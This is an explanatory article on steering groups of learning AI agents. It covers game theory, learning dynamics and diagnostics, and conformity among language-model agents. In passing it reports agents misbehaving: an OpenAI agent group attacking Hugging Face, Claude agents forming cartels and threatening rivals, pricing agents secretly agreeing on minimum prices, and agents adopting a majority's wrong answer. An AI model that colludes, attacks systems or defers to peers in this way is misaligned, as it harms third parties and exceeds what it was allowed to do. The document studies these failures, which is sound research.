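# Adaptive intervention in groups of learning AI agents: steering, unintended coordination and the risks of central control

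## What it means to intervene in a group of learning agents

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to what it earns or observes. When many learning agents share a market, a road network or a computer system, each adapts largely to the others, and the group can settle into behaviour that no designer chose. In adaptive intervention, an outside party tries to correct that behaviour while the agents run. The outside party changes incentives, information, rules or the agents themselves, watches how the group responds, and adjusts.

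Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a small case of such a failure. Anthropic asked a group of agents to manage job queues on a system with finite bandwidth but gave them no way to coordinate. The agents started background programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000. No agent had malfunctioned. Frequent polling is a sensible way to get through a busy queue when few others do it. An agent that held back on its own would presumably have lost its place to the rest, so the remedy has to act on the group.

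### Games, strategies and learning

Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory. A *game* is any situation in which each participant's earnings depend on everyone's actions. A *strategy* is an agent's rule for choosing among its actions, and a *mixed strategy* gives each action a probability. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Vidal notes in *Learning in Multiagent Systems* that two agents may still gain by leaving an equilibrium together, and that a game may have several equilibria, so the definition does not determine which one a group will reach.

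That depends on the *learning dynamics*, which are how the agents' strategies change over time as each adapts to the others. Ordinary machine learning assumes that what is being learned stays fixed, but in a group it changes because the other agents are learning too. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) note in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that if agents who treat one another as part of the environment settle on fixed actions, those actions form a Nash equilibrium.

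Learning agents may never settle on fixed actions. In one of Vidal's examples, two agents choose between actions A and B and do best when their choices differ. Each picks its best reply to the action the other has chosen most often. Both start out expecting B, so both play A. Both then expect A, so both play B, and they keep switching together forever, always getting the worst payoff in the game. *Exploration*, which means trying actions that do not currently look best, can break such a loop.

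*Regret* is what an agent would have earned by playing the best single action over its whole history, minus what it actually earned. A *no-regret learner* is an agent whose average earnings approach what that action would have earned on average. The *planner* is the outside party that intervenes, also called the mediator, platform or controller in some papers.

### The stag hunt

Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, traces this game to a story of Rousseau's, in which hunters can take a deer only if everyone stays at their post, and then a hare runs past one of them. With numbers attached, an agent earns the following:

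| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 4 | 0 |
| Agent hunts hare | 3 | 3 |

When both agents hunt stag, they are at a Nash equilibrium, since an agent that switches to hare sees its payoff drop from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, since an agent that switches to stag drops from 3 to 0, but both agents are better off when they hunt stag.

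Suppose that a share p of an agent's possible partners hunt stag. Hunting stag then earns 4p on average and hunting hare earns 3, so hunting stag is better only if more than 75% of partners hunt stag. Peysakhovich and Lerer's condition gives the threshold for any game of this type as (m − g) / ((h − c) + (m − g)), where h is the payoff for hunting stag together, g for hunting stag alone, c for hunting hare when the partner hunts stag, and m for hunting hare when the partner also hunts hare. In this example, the threshold is 3 / (1 + 3), or 75%.

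In *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of a learning group that Vidal sets out, the number of agents using a strategy grows in proportion to how well the strategy does. If 70 of 100 agents hunt stag, stag earns 2.8 on average against 3 for hare, and one round of Vidal's growth rule lowers the stag hunters' share to 69%. Stag then earns less in the next round, the share falls again, and the group ends up hunting hare. If 80 agents had hunted stag at the start, stag would have earned 3.2 and the share would have risen. The starting points that lead to an equilibrium form its *basin of attraction*. In this model, hare's basin covers three quarters of the range of possible starting shares.

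The agents that end up hunting hare have learned well as individuals. When an agent's partners hunt hare, hare is its best fixed action, so an agent that has hunted hare alongside them has no regret, even though the group earns a quarter less than it could. A planner who checks only whether each agent is learning properly will not detect this loss.

With two agents, the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. Peysakhovich and Lerer show that the pair learns stag if both expectations are above the threshold and hare if both are below it. If one is above and the other below, the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule. When starting expectations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both are above the threshold in 1/16 of starts, both are below it in 9/16, and they are on opposite sides in 6/16.

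A good start also doesn't protect a group permanently when chance plays a part. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) explains that in a finite population whose members occasionally change strategy at random, only the state with the larger basin is stable in the long run. With these payoffs that state is hare, even for a group that began at 80%.

### Learning in parameters and learning in context

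The theory of learning in games mostly concerns agents whose learning rule can be written as an equation. Q-learning, one of the methods in *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026), is typical. The agent keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation, and updates an entry after seeing the action's reward. A setting called the *temperature* controls exploration. The agent picks almost at random when the temperature is high, and nearly always takes the action with the highest value when it is low. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network, but training still stores experience by changing numbers inside the agent.

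A language-model agent usually adapts without a change to its policy. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, define an agent's policy as a function from its history (what it has observed, the messages it has received and what it has done) to probabilities over actions. While the agent runs, this function normally stays the same and the history grows. Memory can preserve that history for longer. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Sap and colleagues ran language-model agents for two weeks with persistent memory, email accounts and file systems.

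Results for Q-learners may not hold for language-model agents, and vice versa. A proof about Q-learners depends on their update rule and often on a particular range of temperatures. Nobody has written down the corresponding rule for a language-model agent, whose behaviour can change at once after a single message and can change back when its memory is wiped. Copies of a language model also tend to act alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of code the same name. A group of copies facing the same situation might well all start on the same side of the 75% threshold, whereas a theoretical model that assumes varied, independent learners would have them start scattered.

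Behaviour can also pass from agent to agent through what they read. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses a cyberattack by a group of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already doing it. Anderson cautions that the strength of this influence is unclear, since the agents that found the shared message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Anderson also reports that OpenAI believes earlier training to work under an orchestrating agent had helped to make these agents defer to others. The two kinds of learning may therefore have interacted, with what the agents had learned in their parameters affecting how they responded to their context.

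Experiments are therefore needed to show how much of the older work carries over. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods by which a designer or the agents themselves learn to reward cooperation. They found that these methods were limited to fairly simple reinforcement learners and had not really transferred to language-model agents by February 2025.

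### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by asking whether the agents ought to be cooperating and how far their goals agree.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the experimenters built in the clash, the figures show how much damage incompatible conventions can do but not how often such clashes arise.

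*Conflict* has a broader meaning here than in everyday speech, covering any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could be better for some of them and worse for none. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 test called GovSim, in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Anthropic's flooded queue is also a conflict in this sense, because each agent had its own jobs to place and they would have been better off if they had all polled less.

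*Collusion* is cooperation that harms others or defeats the purpose of the system, as when competing sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense. It is *tacit* if the agents collude without making an agreement or exchanging messages.

The stag hunt is close to the border between miscoordination and conflict. The two agents earn different amounts whenever they act differently, so their goals are not identical, but neither has a reason to desert a partner who hunts stag. Agents keep hunting hare because they doubt that the others will hunt stag.

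The type of failure affects how the problem is likely to develop, as well as how to fix it. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because in those cases the agents' own objectives diverge from the outcome people want. Fixing one failure can also worsen another. Anderson warns that training agents to defer to a group makes large-scale collusion more likely, and that training them to resist exploitation has drawbacks too: Claude models that Anthropic had trained to withstand hostile agents formed cartels and threatened rivals in a business simulation.

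Some failures fit none of the three headings. Huang and colleagues observed groups that followed a majority or a designated leader even when better evidence pointed the other way, although no agent stood to gain by it. Hammond and colleagues treat failures of competence separately, as a matter of risk factors rather than incentives.

### The intervention loop

A fixed rule is the simplest intervention, and it can be enough when the programs never change. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, followed two booksellers whose software reacted to each other's prices. Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then set its own at 1.270589 times the first's. Both prices rose about 27% with each cycle, up to $23.7 million, before somebody noticed. A price ceiling would have stopped the rise and kept working, because neither program was learning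 and so neither could adapt to it.

Learning agents adapt to the rule. Huang and colleagues let agents pay a fee to secure a place in a cheap, fast queue for computing time, and studied how some of them could use that option repeatedly to crowd out the others. A planner who sets such a fee permanently has to guess in advance how the agents will respond.

The adaptive alternative is to observe the agents, predict their behavior, act, and then repeat the cycle. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) divides time into seasons. At the start of each season, the planner uses the record of earlier seasons to set every agent's incentives. The agents respond, and at the end of the season the planner receives a noisy record of what they did.

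Prediction is the hard step because it requires some model of the agents. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) consider a planner who does not know what the agents value. Their procedure infers the agents' preferences from the outcomes of play, computes which equilibrium would suit the planner best, and uses payments to steer the agents towards it, interleaving these steps as play continues. In the stag hunt, the same loop would mean counting the stag hunters, estimating how fast their share is falling, intervening, and counting again. Once the share is safely above 75%, the learning dynamics raise it further without intervention, at least where there is little noise.

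### What a planner can change

*Steering* means moving the learning dynamics towards a chosen outcome, usually by payments. Payments are one lever among several:

- Payments: the planner adds to what certain outcomes earn, for instance by compensating agents that hunt stag alone.
- Learning parameters: the planner changes how agents explore or weigh risk and leaves the payoffs alone. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) derives how many agents' attitudes to risk it must alter, and by how much, for the better equilibrium to win out.
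- Membership: the planner adds, removes or replaces agents. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) asks whether a single ordinary player can steer the others purely by how it plays.
- Information: the planner decides what the agents find out about the situation and about one another.
- Communication channels: the planner decides who can send messages to whom. Anthropic suggests a shared forum as a possible cure for flooded queues, though its pricing agents used a private channel to agree on minimum prices.
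- Rules and sanctions: the planner forbids or limits actions and attaches consequences to breaches. Huang and colleagues found that warnings alone often failed when nothing in the environment enforced them.

Some interventions work in more than one way. Peysakhovich and Lerer give a single agent a new objective that counts its partner's earnings as much as its own. With the payoffs in the table above, that agent would hunt stag if it expected more than 37.5% of its partners to do so, rather than the usual 75%. In their simulations of two-player stag hunts, one such agent helped almost as much as two, but in a fully connected group of five, even several sometimes made no difference.

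The interventions available to a planner depend on who owns the agents. A company that runs its own fleet can retrain or replace its members. When independent, self-interested parties build the agents, Hammond and colleagues expect little from any intervention that requires all the agents to use the same learning algorithm or accept new objectives. A marketplace or regulator can then mainly change payments, information, channels and rules.

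## Diagnosing cycles and bad equilibria, and adjusting how agents learn

When agents are doing badly, a planner first has to find out whether they are stuck at a bad equilibrium or keep cycling, because a remedy for one condition can bring on the other. Stuck agents need a push towards a better equilibrium, while cycling agents need their movement damped. The diagnosis starts from how the agents learn.

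### The replicator equation

Replicator dynamics, which the previous section used for a population, also describes two agents that each learn by reinforcement. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, write the first agent's learning as

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [ (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay ]

Here xᵢ is the probability that the agent chooses action i, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that probability changes. The agent's payoff table is A, and y lists the other agent's probabilities. (Ay)ᵢ is the average payoff of action i against the other agent's current strategy, and x·Ay is the agent's average payoff from its current mix of actions. When action i earns more than the agent's average, the bracket is positive and the agent uses that action more.

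The xᵢ in front of the bracket makes the change proportional to how often the agent already uses the action. So a rarely used action recovers slowly, no matter how good it has become, and an action with probability zero stays at zero. The second agent has an equation of the same form with its own payoffs.

The replicator equation describes change in infinitely small steps. Its counterpart for agents that learn in rounds is the *multiplicative-weights update*. After each round, the agent multiplies the probability of each action by e^(ε × payoff), where ε is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to one.

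### Matching pennies, round by round

In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from its opponent if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time.

Suppose that the matcher starts at 60% heads and the opponent at 50%, with a step size of 0.5. In round 1 heads and tails earn the matcher the same, so it stays at 60%. The opponent loses 0.2 on average with heads and gains 0.2 with tails. It multiplies its weight on heads by e^(−0.1), or 0.905, and its weight on tails by e^(0.1), or 1.105, which brings heads down to 45%. In round 2 the matcher finds that heads now loses 0.1 on average, and it cuts heads to 58%. The opponent, still facing a matcher that favours heads, drops to 40%. Carrying on in this way gives:

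| Round | Matcher: heads | Opponent: heads | Matcher: average so far | Opponent: average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 53% | 37% | 58% | 43% |
| 8 | 30% | 51% | 47% | 42% |
| 12 | 57% | 78% | 45% | 52% |
| 16 | 85% | 36% | 54% | 53% |
| 20 | 34% | 8% | 55% | 45% |
| 24 | 4% | 56% | 48% | 43% |
| 28 | 29% | 97% | 43% | 49% |

The agents circle the equilibrium and move further out on every turn, but their averages stay fairly close to 50%. The matcher shifts towards heads only after rounds in which the opponent shows heads more than half the time. As long as the matcher keeps reversing direction, the opponent's excesses of heads and tails must roughly cancel.

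The outward movement comes from the step size. Under the replicator equation, the two strategies would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, in a suitable measure. An agent that learns in rounds instead takes a straight step along this curved path and lands slightly outside it. The distance from equilibrium grows about 4.5-fold on each early cycle with a step size of 0.5 and by 17% with a step size of 0.05, so slower learning delays the problem here without removing it.

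Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, prove that this happens well beyond matching pennies. In nearly all zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, some starting points arbitrarily close to equilibrium lead each agent to eventually put almost all its probability on a single action. If the equilibrium is mixed, the agents keep leaving such extremes and returning to similar ones.

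### Chaos and the limits of prediction

A group that cycles regularly is at least predictable, but Sato and colleagues found that agents learning to play rock-paper-scissors can become unpredictable. They changed the game slightly, so that in a tie one player gained a small amount from the other, and followed two agents that learned by the replicator equation.

To detect chaos, they computed *Lyapunov exponents*, which measure how quickly two almost identical starting points move apart. A clearly positive exponent indicates chaos. When the payoff for a tie was zero, every exponent was effectively zero and the agents moved in regular loops. When the payoff for a tie was 0.25, the result depended on where the agents began. If the first agent started by choosing rock half the time, the paths were chaotic when it initially chose paper 1%, 2% or 3% of the time, and regular when it chose paper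 4% or 5% of the time.

The largest exponent at that tie payment was about 0.049 per unit of time, so a small error in measuring the starting strategies doubles roughly every 14 units. Measuring them ten times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about 47 units. A planner facing such a group can make short forecasts and correct them often, but cannot plan a long course of interventions in advance. Forecasting gets harder as the number of strategies to track grows. Sato and colleagues argue that with more than about five dimensions, extrapolating another player's learning takes an enormous amount of data.

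Even on a chaotic path, each agent's average payoff in this game remains predictable because it equals the equilibrium payoff. But the agent's earnings vary more from step to step than they would at equilibrium.

Chaos also occurs in games other than rock-paper-scissors. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random and found that learning settled in some, cycled in others and became chaotic in the rest. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that even two agents with two actions each may learn chaotically. It is less clear how often this matters outside models, and the same paper raises the objection that real players would probably change how they learn as the game went on.

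### Telling a cycle, chaos and a bad equilibrium apart

The planner needs a record of each agent's strategy over time, ideally its action probabilities. If the planner can't read these, it can count how often each agent chose each action in successive short windows.

To check whether a group has settled, a planner could copy the test that Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) use in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*. They find the highest and lowest probability that each agent gave to each action over the last 2,500 rounds. If the gap is less than 0.001% of the highest value for every action, they count the group as settled.

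The test needs to measure relative change. An agent near an extreme may choose one action 99.9% of the time for many rounds while its probability of choosing another falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. That is a 90% drop, but someone who logged only the agent's actions would see nearly the same choice every round and might conclude that it had stopped learning. These periods of near-constant play can also get longer. In a non-zero-sum version of rock-paper-scissors, Sato and colleagues saw agents move from rock to paper to scissors and spend steadily more time near each. A window of fixed length will eventually fit inside one of these periods, so the planner should lengthen the window as the run goes on.

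If the group hasn't settled, the next step is to plot its mix of actions over time. In a cycle, the actions rise and fall in a fixed order, although each phase may lengthen and the swings may widen, as they do in the matching pennies table. Chaotic paths can also follow a recognisable order for a while, so a better test is to save the state of the group, restart two copies with a tiny difference, and measure the gap between them over time. In a regular cycle the gap grows slowly if at all, whereas in chaos it grows exponentially until the copies have nothing in common. Copies of agents that choose at random will drift apart anyway, so both need the same random numbers. If that is impossible, as it often will be with language-model agents, the planner can restart several exact copies to see how far chance alone separates them.

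The mix of actions in each round is a better guide to whether agents have reached equilibrium than their average behaviour. Someone who saw only the last two columns of the matching pennies table would think that the agents were close to equilibrium. *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* describes groups of 12 people who played 100 rounds under different payoffs for winning. Equilibrium theory predicts the same even mix at every payoff, but the groups strayed furthest from it when winning paid only slightly more than tying. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, also found persistent cycles among human players, so cycles can persist even when decisions are noisy.

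Averages can hide losses as well as movement. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) study a large population choosing between two roads that get slower as they fill. They prove that each road's average traffic and average travel time always approach their equilibrium values, even when the population's behaviour is chaotic. But travellers are worse off than they would be at equilibrium. Suppose the first road's travel time is 0.7 times its share of the traffic and the second's is 0.3 times its share. At equilibrium, 30% of travellers take the first road and everyone's travel time is 0.21. If that share alternates between 10% and 50%, it still averages 30%, and each road's travel time still averages 0.21. But the average traveller's time rises to 0.25, because more people are on a road when it is slow. To detect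 this loss, a planner has to weight each road's travel time in each round by the number of agents who used it.

In simulations, Bielawski and colleagues found that some chaotic paths left the population better off than some regular cycles did, so less chaos is not always an improvement either.

A group whose behaviour has settled may still be stuck with a poor outcome, and a short trial can show why. The planner has one agent try a different action while the others carry on as before. If that agent earns more, the group wasn't at an equilibrium, and its members may have been wrong about actions they never tried. Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Adaptive Strategies*, show how learning can stop in such a state. Their agents share a forecast that matches every payoff they observe but may be wrong about the payoffs of other strategies, and they never get the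 data to correct it. Better information or some exploration may be enough to move them out of this state.

If the lone agent earns less, the planner can have several agents switch together. This trial should be brief, since the other agents will start learning from it. If the agents gain from switching together but each would lose by switching alone, the group is at a bad equilibrium, like hunters who all chase hares. More accurate information about current payoffs won't change their behavior, because each is already making its best reply.

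### Slower learning and more exploration

A planner that owns the agents can change how they learn. The simplest option is to reduce the step size, which works for the two roads. Bielawski and colleagues prove that the population reaches equilibrium if every agent learns slowly enough, and becomes chaotic if the roads have different costs and every agent learns fast enough. But slow learners take longer to respond when conditions change. In matching pennies, slower learning only delays the spiral, so some groups need another remedy.

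More exploration is one. In the model that Hussain and colleagues study, a Q-learning agent updates its value Q for each action after every round:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × reward

The learning rate α sets how fast old rewards lose weight in the agent's value estimates, Q. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where T is the temperature.

Exploration damps cycles. The more an agent's strategy favours one action, the more strongly exploration pulls it back towards an even mix. If T is high enough, this pull outweighs the agents' influence on one another, and their strategies converge from any starting point to a single *quantal response equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, the agents' choices produce rewards that lead to the same choices under the e^(reward/T) rule. As T falls towards zero, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

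How much exploration does a group need? When each pair of linked agents has exactly opposed interests, any amount above zero is enough. In other games, Hussain and colleagues prove that it is sufficient for T to exceed half the product of two numbers. The first measures how far the interests of linked agents coincide, so partners with more in common need more exploration. The second depends on the network. In a ring it is 2 however many agents there are, while in a fully connected group it is the number of other agents. A star, in which one central agent deals with all the rest, falls in between if every link carries the same game. For the Shapley game, a three-action game in which some simpler learning rules never settle, the first number is 2, and the temperatures that guarantee convergence are:

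| Network | 15 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | above 2 | above 2 |
| Star | above 3.7 | above 9.9 |
| Fully connected | above 14 | above 99 |

Lower temperatures may also work, since these are sufficient conditions and not exact limits. In simulations, though, the lowest temperature that worked followed the same pattern, staying flat as the ring grew and rising in proportion to the number of agents in the fully connected group.

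This partly answers a discouraging earlier result. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) found that in complicated random games, the range of settings in which learning settles shrinks to nothing as players are added. In those games every player affects every other, so a planner that can limit who interacts with whom may be able to add agents without losing stability.

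The temperatures in the table are not directly comparable across networks, however, because an agent's reward in this model is the sum of what it earns from each neighbour. If the neighbours all behave alike, rewards are seven times larger with 14 neighbours than with two, so a temperature of 14 in the full network makes choices no more random than a temperature of 2 in the ring. If agents earned the average over their neighbours instead, the guaranteed temperature for the full network would no longer rise with its size.

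### What exploration costs

An agent that explores keeps choosing some actions it has learned are worse. Suppose that at the quantal response equilibrium an agent chooses its better action 80% of the time and its worse one 20%. The better action must then earn about 1.39T more. The agent gives up that difference on a fifth of its moves, so it loses an average of 0.28T per round. In the general formula from Hussain and colleagues, the loss is T times a quantity that depends on how uneven the agent's choices are. In matching pennies the loss is zero, because an even mix is already the equilibrium.

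Enough exploration leaves a group only one place to settle, but that outcome can be a bad one, and the loss in payoff can be much larger where agents need to coordinate. For two agents in the stag hunt of the previous section, the guarantee requires a temperature just above 5. At that temperature, they would hunt stag 44% of the time and earn about 2.45 each, less than the 3 they would get by always hunting hare.

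Hussain and colleagues reduce what agents lose to exploration by lowering it in stages. The planner starts with temperatures high enough to guarantee convergence and lets the agents settle. It then lowers the temperature of the agent losing most to exploration, waits, and applies the 2,500-round test or a shorter version. When the group no longer settles, the planner stops and keeps the last stable strategies. In 500 random games among 15 agents in a ring, the method generally brought the group closer to a Nash equilibrium. It needs a central party that can read every agent's strategy and set every agent's temperature.

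The guarantee also relies on a simplified model of learning, in which each agent learns what every action would have earned, including those it didn't choose, and the situation never changes from round to round. The temperature setting on a language model is a different thing, since it randomises the choice of words and has no fixed relation to the rewards of the agent's actions.

Not every kind of randomness helps. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, added mistakes to several learning rules. Some patterns of mistakes turned chaos into convergence to a Nash equilibrium, while others led to cycles or chaos.

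### Optimistic updates

The spiral in matching pennies also stops if each agent anticipates the other's movement. In an *optimistic* update, the agent replaces the latest payoff of each action with twice that payoff minus the one before, as if the latest change were about to repeat. In round 2 of the example, the matcher sees the payoff of heads fall from 0 to −0.1, so it counts heads as −0.2 and changes direction sooner. With the same starting point and step size as before, both agents are within two percentage points of 50% by round 12, whereas the opponent was at 78% under the ordinary rule.

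But the planner must know what kind of game the agents are in. Cheung and Piliouras prove that the two rules' behaviour reverses in coordination games, where both agents receive the same payoff. The optimistic rule becomes chaotic, while the ordinary rule draws nearby starting points together. Their method tracks the volume of a set of starting points, and they caution that a shrinking volume doesn't always mean a stable group. Still, a planner who uses optimistic updates to calm a group of competitors should reconsider them if the agents start working towards a shared goal.

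### Changing attitudes to risk

Exploration and optimistic updates are remedies for cycling. If a group has instead settled on the worse of two equilibria, one way to help it leave is to make some agents more willing to take risks.

In the model of *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, agents choose between a rewarding but risky action, A, and a safer one, B. An agent that chooses A earns 4 if its partner does too and 0 otherwise, while one that chooses B earns 3 if its partner chooses A and 2 if its partner chooses B. One agent at a time reconsiders its action. It usually picks the action it values more given what the others are doing, but occasionally makes a mistake.

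Each agent values an uncertain payoff Z as (1/β) log E[e^(βZ)], where E denotes the average over possible outcomes. When β is positive, good outcomes weigh more heavily and the agent seeks risk. When β is negative, it avoids risk, and at β = 0 it is risk-neutral and values Z at its average. In this game, a risk-neutral agent prefers A once more than two thirds of the group choose it, while an agent with β = 2 prefers A once about 2% do.

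The planner doesn't need to act if the agents' threshold τ is below one half. In a large enough group, A then wins in the long run because it takes fewer mistakes to move the group from B to A than to move it back. If τ is above one half, the planner must change a share of the agents greater than 2τ − 1. For risk-neutral agents in this game, that is more than a third.

Counting mistakes in a group of 100 shows why. If the planner changes nobody, the group needs 67 mistakes to move from B to A but only 34 to move back. Now suppose the planner gives 34 agents a β of 2. Starting from B, three mistakes are enough to make all 34 switch to A. Another 33 mistakes among the remaining agents then bring the number choosing A to 67, and everyone else follows. The move back from A still begins with 34 mistakes, so the hardest stage on the way to A now takes one fewer mistake than the hardest stage on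 the way back.

The size of the change matters too. Solving the model's threshold formula for this game shows that the planner needs to change just over a third of the agents if β is above about 0.57. If β is between about 0.28 and 0.57, the planner must change more than two thirds of them, and that share rises towards 100% as β falls. Below 0.28, even changing every agent would fail. A higher β can't make up for changing too few agents, since the planner still needs to change 34 out of 100 at β = 2.

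Changing too few agents can leave the group worse off. If the planner gives between about 4% and 33% of a large group a β of 2, the changed agents settle on A and the rest stay with B. Average earnings, which were 2 when everyone chose B, fall to 1.97 if the planner changes 30% of the agents and to 1.92 at worst. A planner who starts with a small pilot would therefore see a small loss, even if the full intervention would have doubled earnings to 4.

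Changing the agents' attitudes to risk is also more efficient than adding risk-seeking agents. The planner would have to add 51 to the original 100 to get the same result, because the group would grow and all the cautious agents would remain.

The proof applies to the very long run, as mistakes become extremely rare, and does not estimate how long the change takes. Since the group still needs dozens of mistakes to get from B to A, a planner who only adjusted attitudes might wait indefinitely. The planner could shorten the wait by also moving enough agents to A directly, or by paying them to switch.

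## Diagnosing conformity, congestion and conflict among language-model agents

Language-model agents, unlike the agents in the previous section, have no known learning rule, but a planner can still measure how their choices respond to what they see. When they can see one another's choices, much of their response is a tendency to follow the majority, which a short formula describes well.

### How strongly agents follow a majority

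In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave groups of agents a choice between two meaningless options, k and z. Each group started evenly split. One agent at a time, picked at random, read a list of the other agents' current choices and chose again. The prompt offered no reward and did not ask the agents to agree. The agents had no memory, so only their choices carried over from one step to the next.

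For nearly every model, the chance that an agent chose the first option came close to

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the first option's lead, meaning its share of the group minus the other option's share, so a 60–40 split gives m = 0.2. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The number β is the *majority force*. Agents with β = 0 choose at random, and agents with a very large β always join the majority. Two values of β show how much depends on it:

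| Majority's current share | Chance of joining it, β = 0.5 | Chance of joining it, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 65% |
| 75% | 62% | 82% |
| 90% | 69% | 92% |
| 95% | 71% | 94% |

When β is 0.5, a majority always attracts a smaller share of new choices than it already holds, so it shrinks until the group is evenly split. When β is 1.5, a 60% majority attracts 65% of new choices and keeps growing until it reaches about 93%, where its share of new choices equals the share it already holds.

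The lead m settles where m = tanh(βm). For β = 0.5 the only solution is m = 0, an even split. For β = 1.5 an even split is still a solution, but even the slightest lead grows until m reaches 0.86 or −0.86, depending on which option gets ahead first. The behaviour changes at β = 1.

A 93% majority still leaves three or four dissenters in a group of 50. For the whole group to agree, β has to exceed roughly ½ ln N, where N is the number of agents. This is because an agent facing a unanimous group dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), which equals 1/N at the threshold. Only about one choice in N then goes against the group, so the number of dissenters will often fall to zero by chance. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The time to reach agreement grows slowly with group size above the threshold but exponentially below it, so a large group below the threshold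 will in practice never agree.

For most models the majority force also weakens as the group grows, so each model has a size beyond which its agents stop reaching full agreement:

| Model | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 agents |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 |

AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* gives 1,000 as the top of the range, but that was just the largest group tested, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at that size. Groups of 50 agents running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never agreed in 20 attempts. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the only model the formula fitted badly.

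These models date from 2023 and 2024, so a planner should not apply the limits to current ones. Measuring β again is easy and doesn't require a running group. The planner shows a single agent made-up lists of the planned length, with different splits, records how often it joins the majority, and compares the fitted β with 1 and with ½ ln N.

If a group needs to agree and its β is too low, the simplest remedy is to make the group smaller. De Marzo and colleagues started with 150 agents running Llama 3 70B and split them by opinion whenever they failed to agree. The large group kept splitting, but a subgroup of 25 soon agreed. Different subgroups may still disagree with one another, so splitting helps only when the shared choice matters within each team.

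Agreement is harmful when the majority is wrong. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a test in which models compared the lengths of lines. They were always right on their own, but many gave the wrong answer after reading that a group of others had chosen it. This effect was stronger when the others were described as "scientists" or "judges" than when they were described as "kids". A planner can detect conformity by recording each agent's answer before and after it sees the others' answers. The obvious remedy is to take a vote on the first answers. The models' perfect scores in isolation support this remedy, but the experiment did not test it in a working group.

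### Groups that lock in an option their members disfavour

Agents usually have some preference between real options, and conformity can override it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the list experiment with nine newer models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, and 100 pairs of opinions, from cats against dogs to punitive against rehabilitative justice. These models are no longer the latest either, but the same kind of formula fitted them once it had a second term:

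P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The bias h measures the agents' own preference. An agent is equally likely to choose either option when the one it disfavours leads by h. With h = 0.1, for example, this happens when 55% of the group has chosen the disfavoured option and 45% has chosen the other.

A group can get stuck on the disfavoured option if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

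This limit is 0.14 for β = 1.5 and 0.43 for β = 3. So when the majority force is strong, a group can stay with an option even if its members need to see about 70% support for it to have a 50% chance of choosing it.

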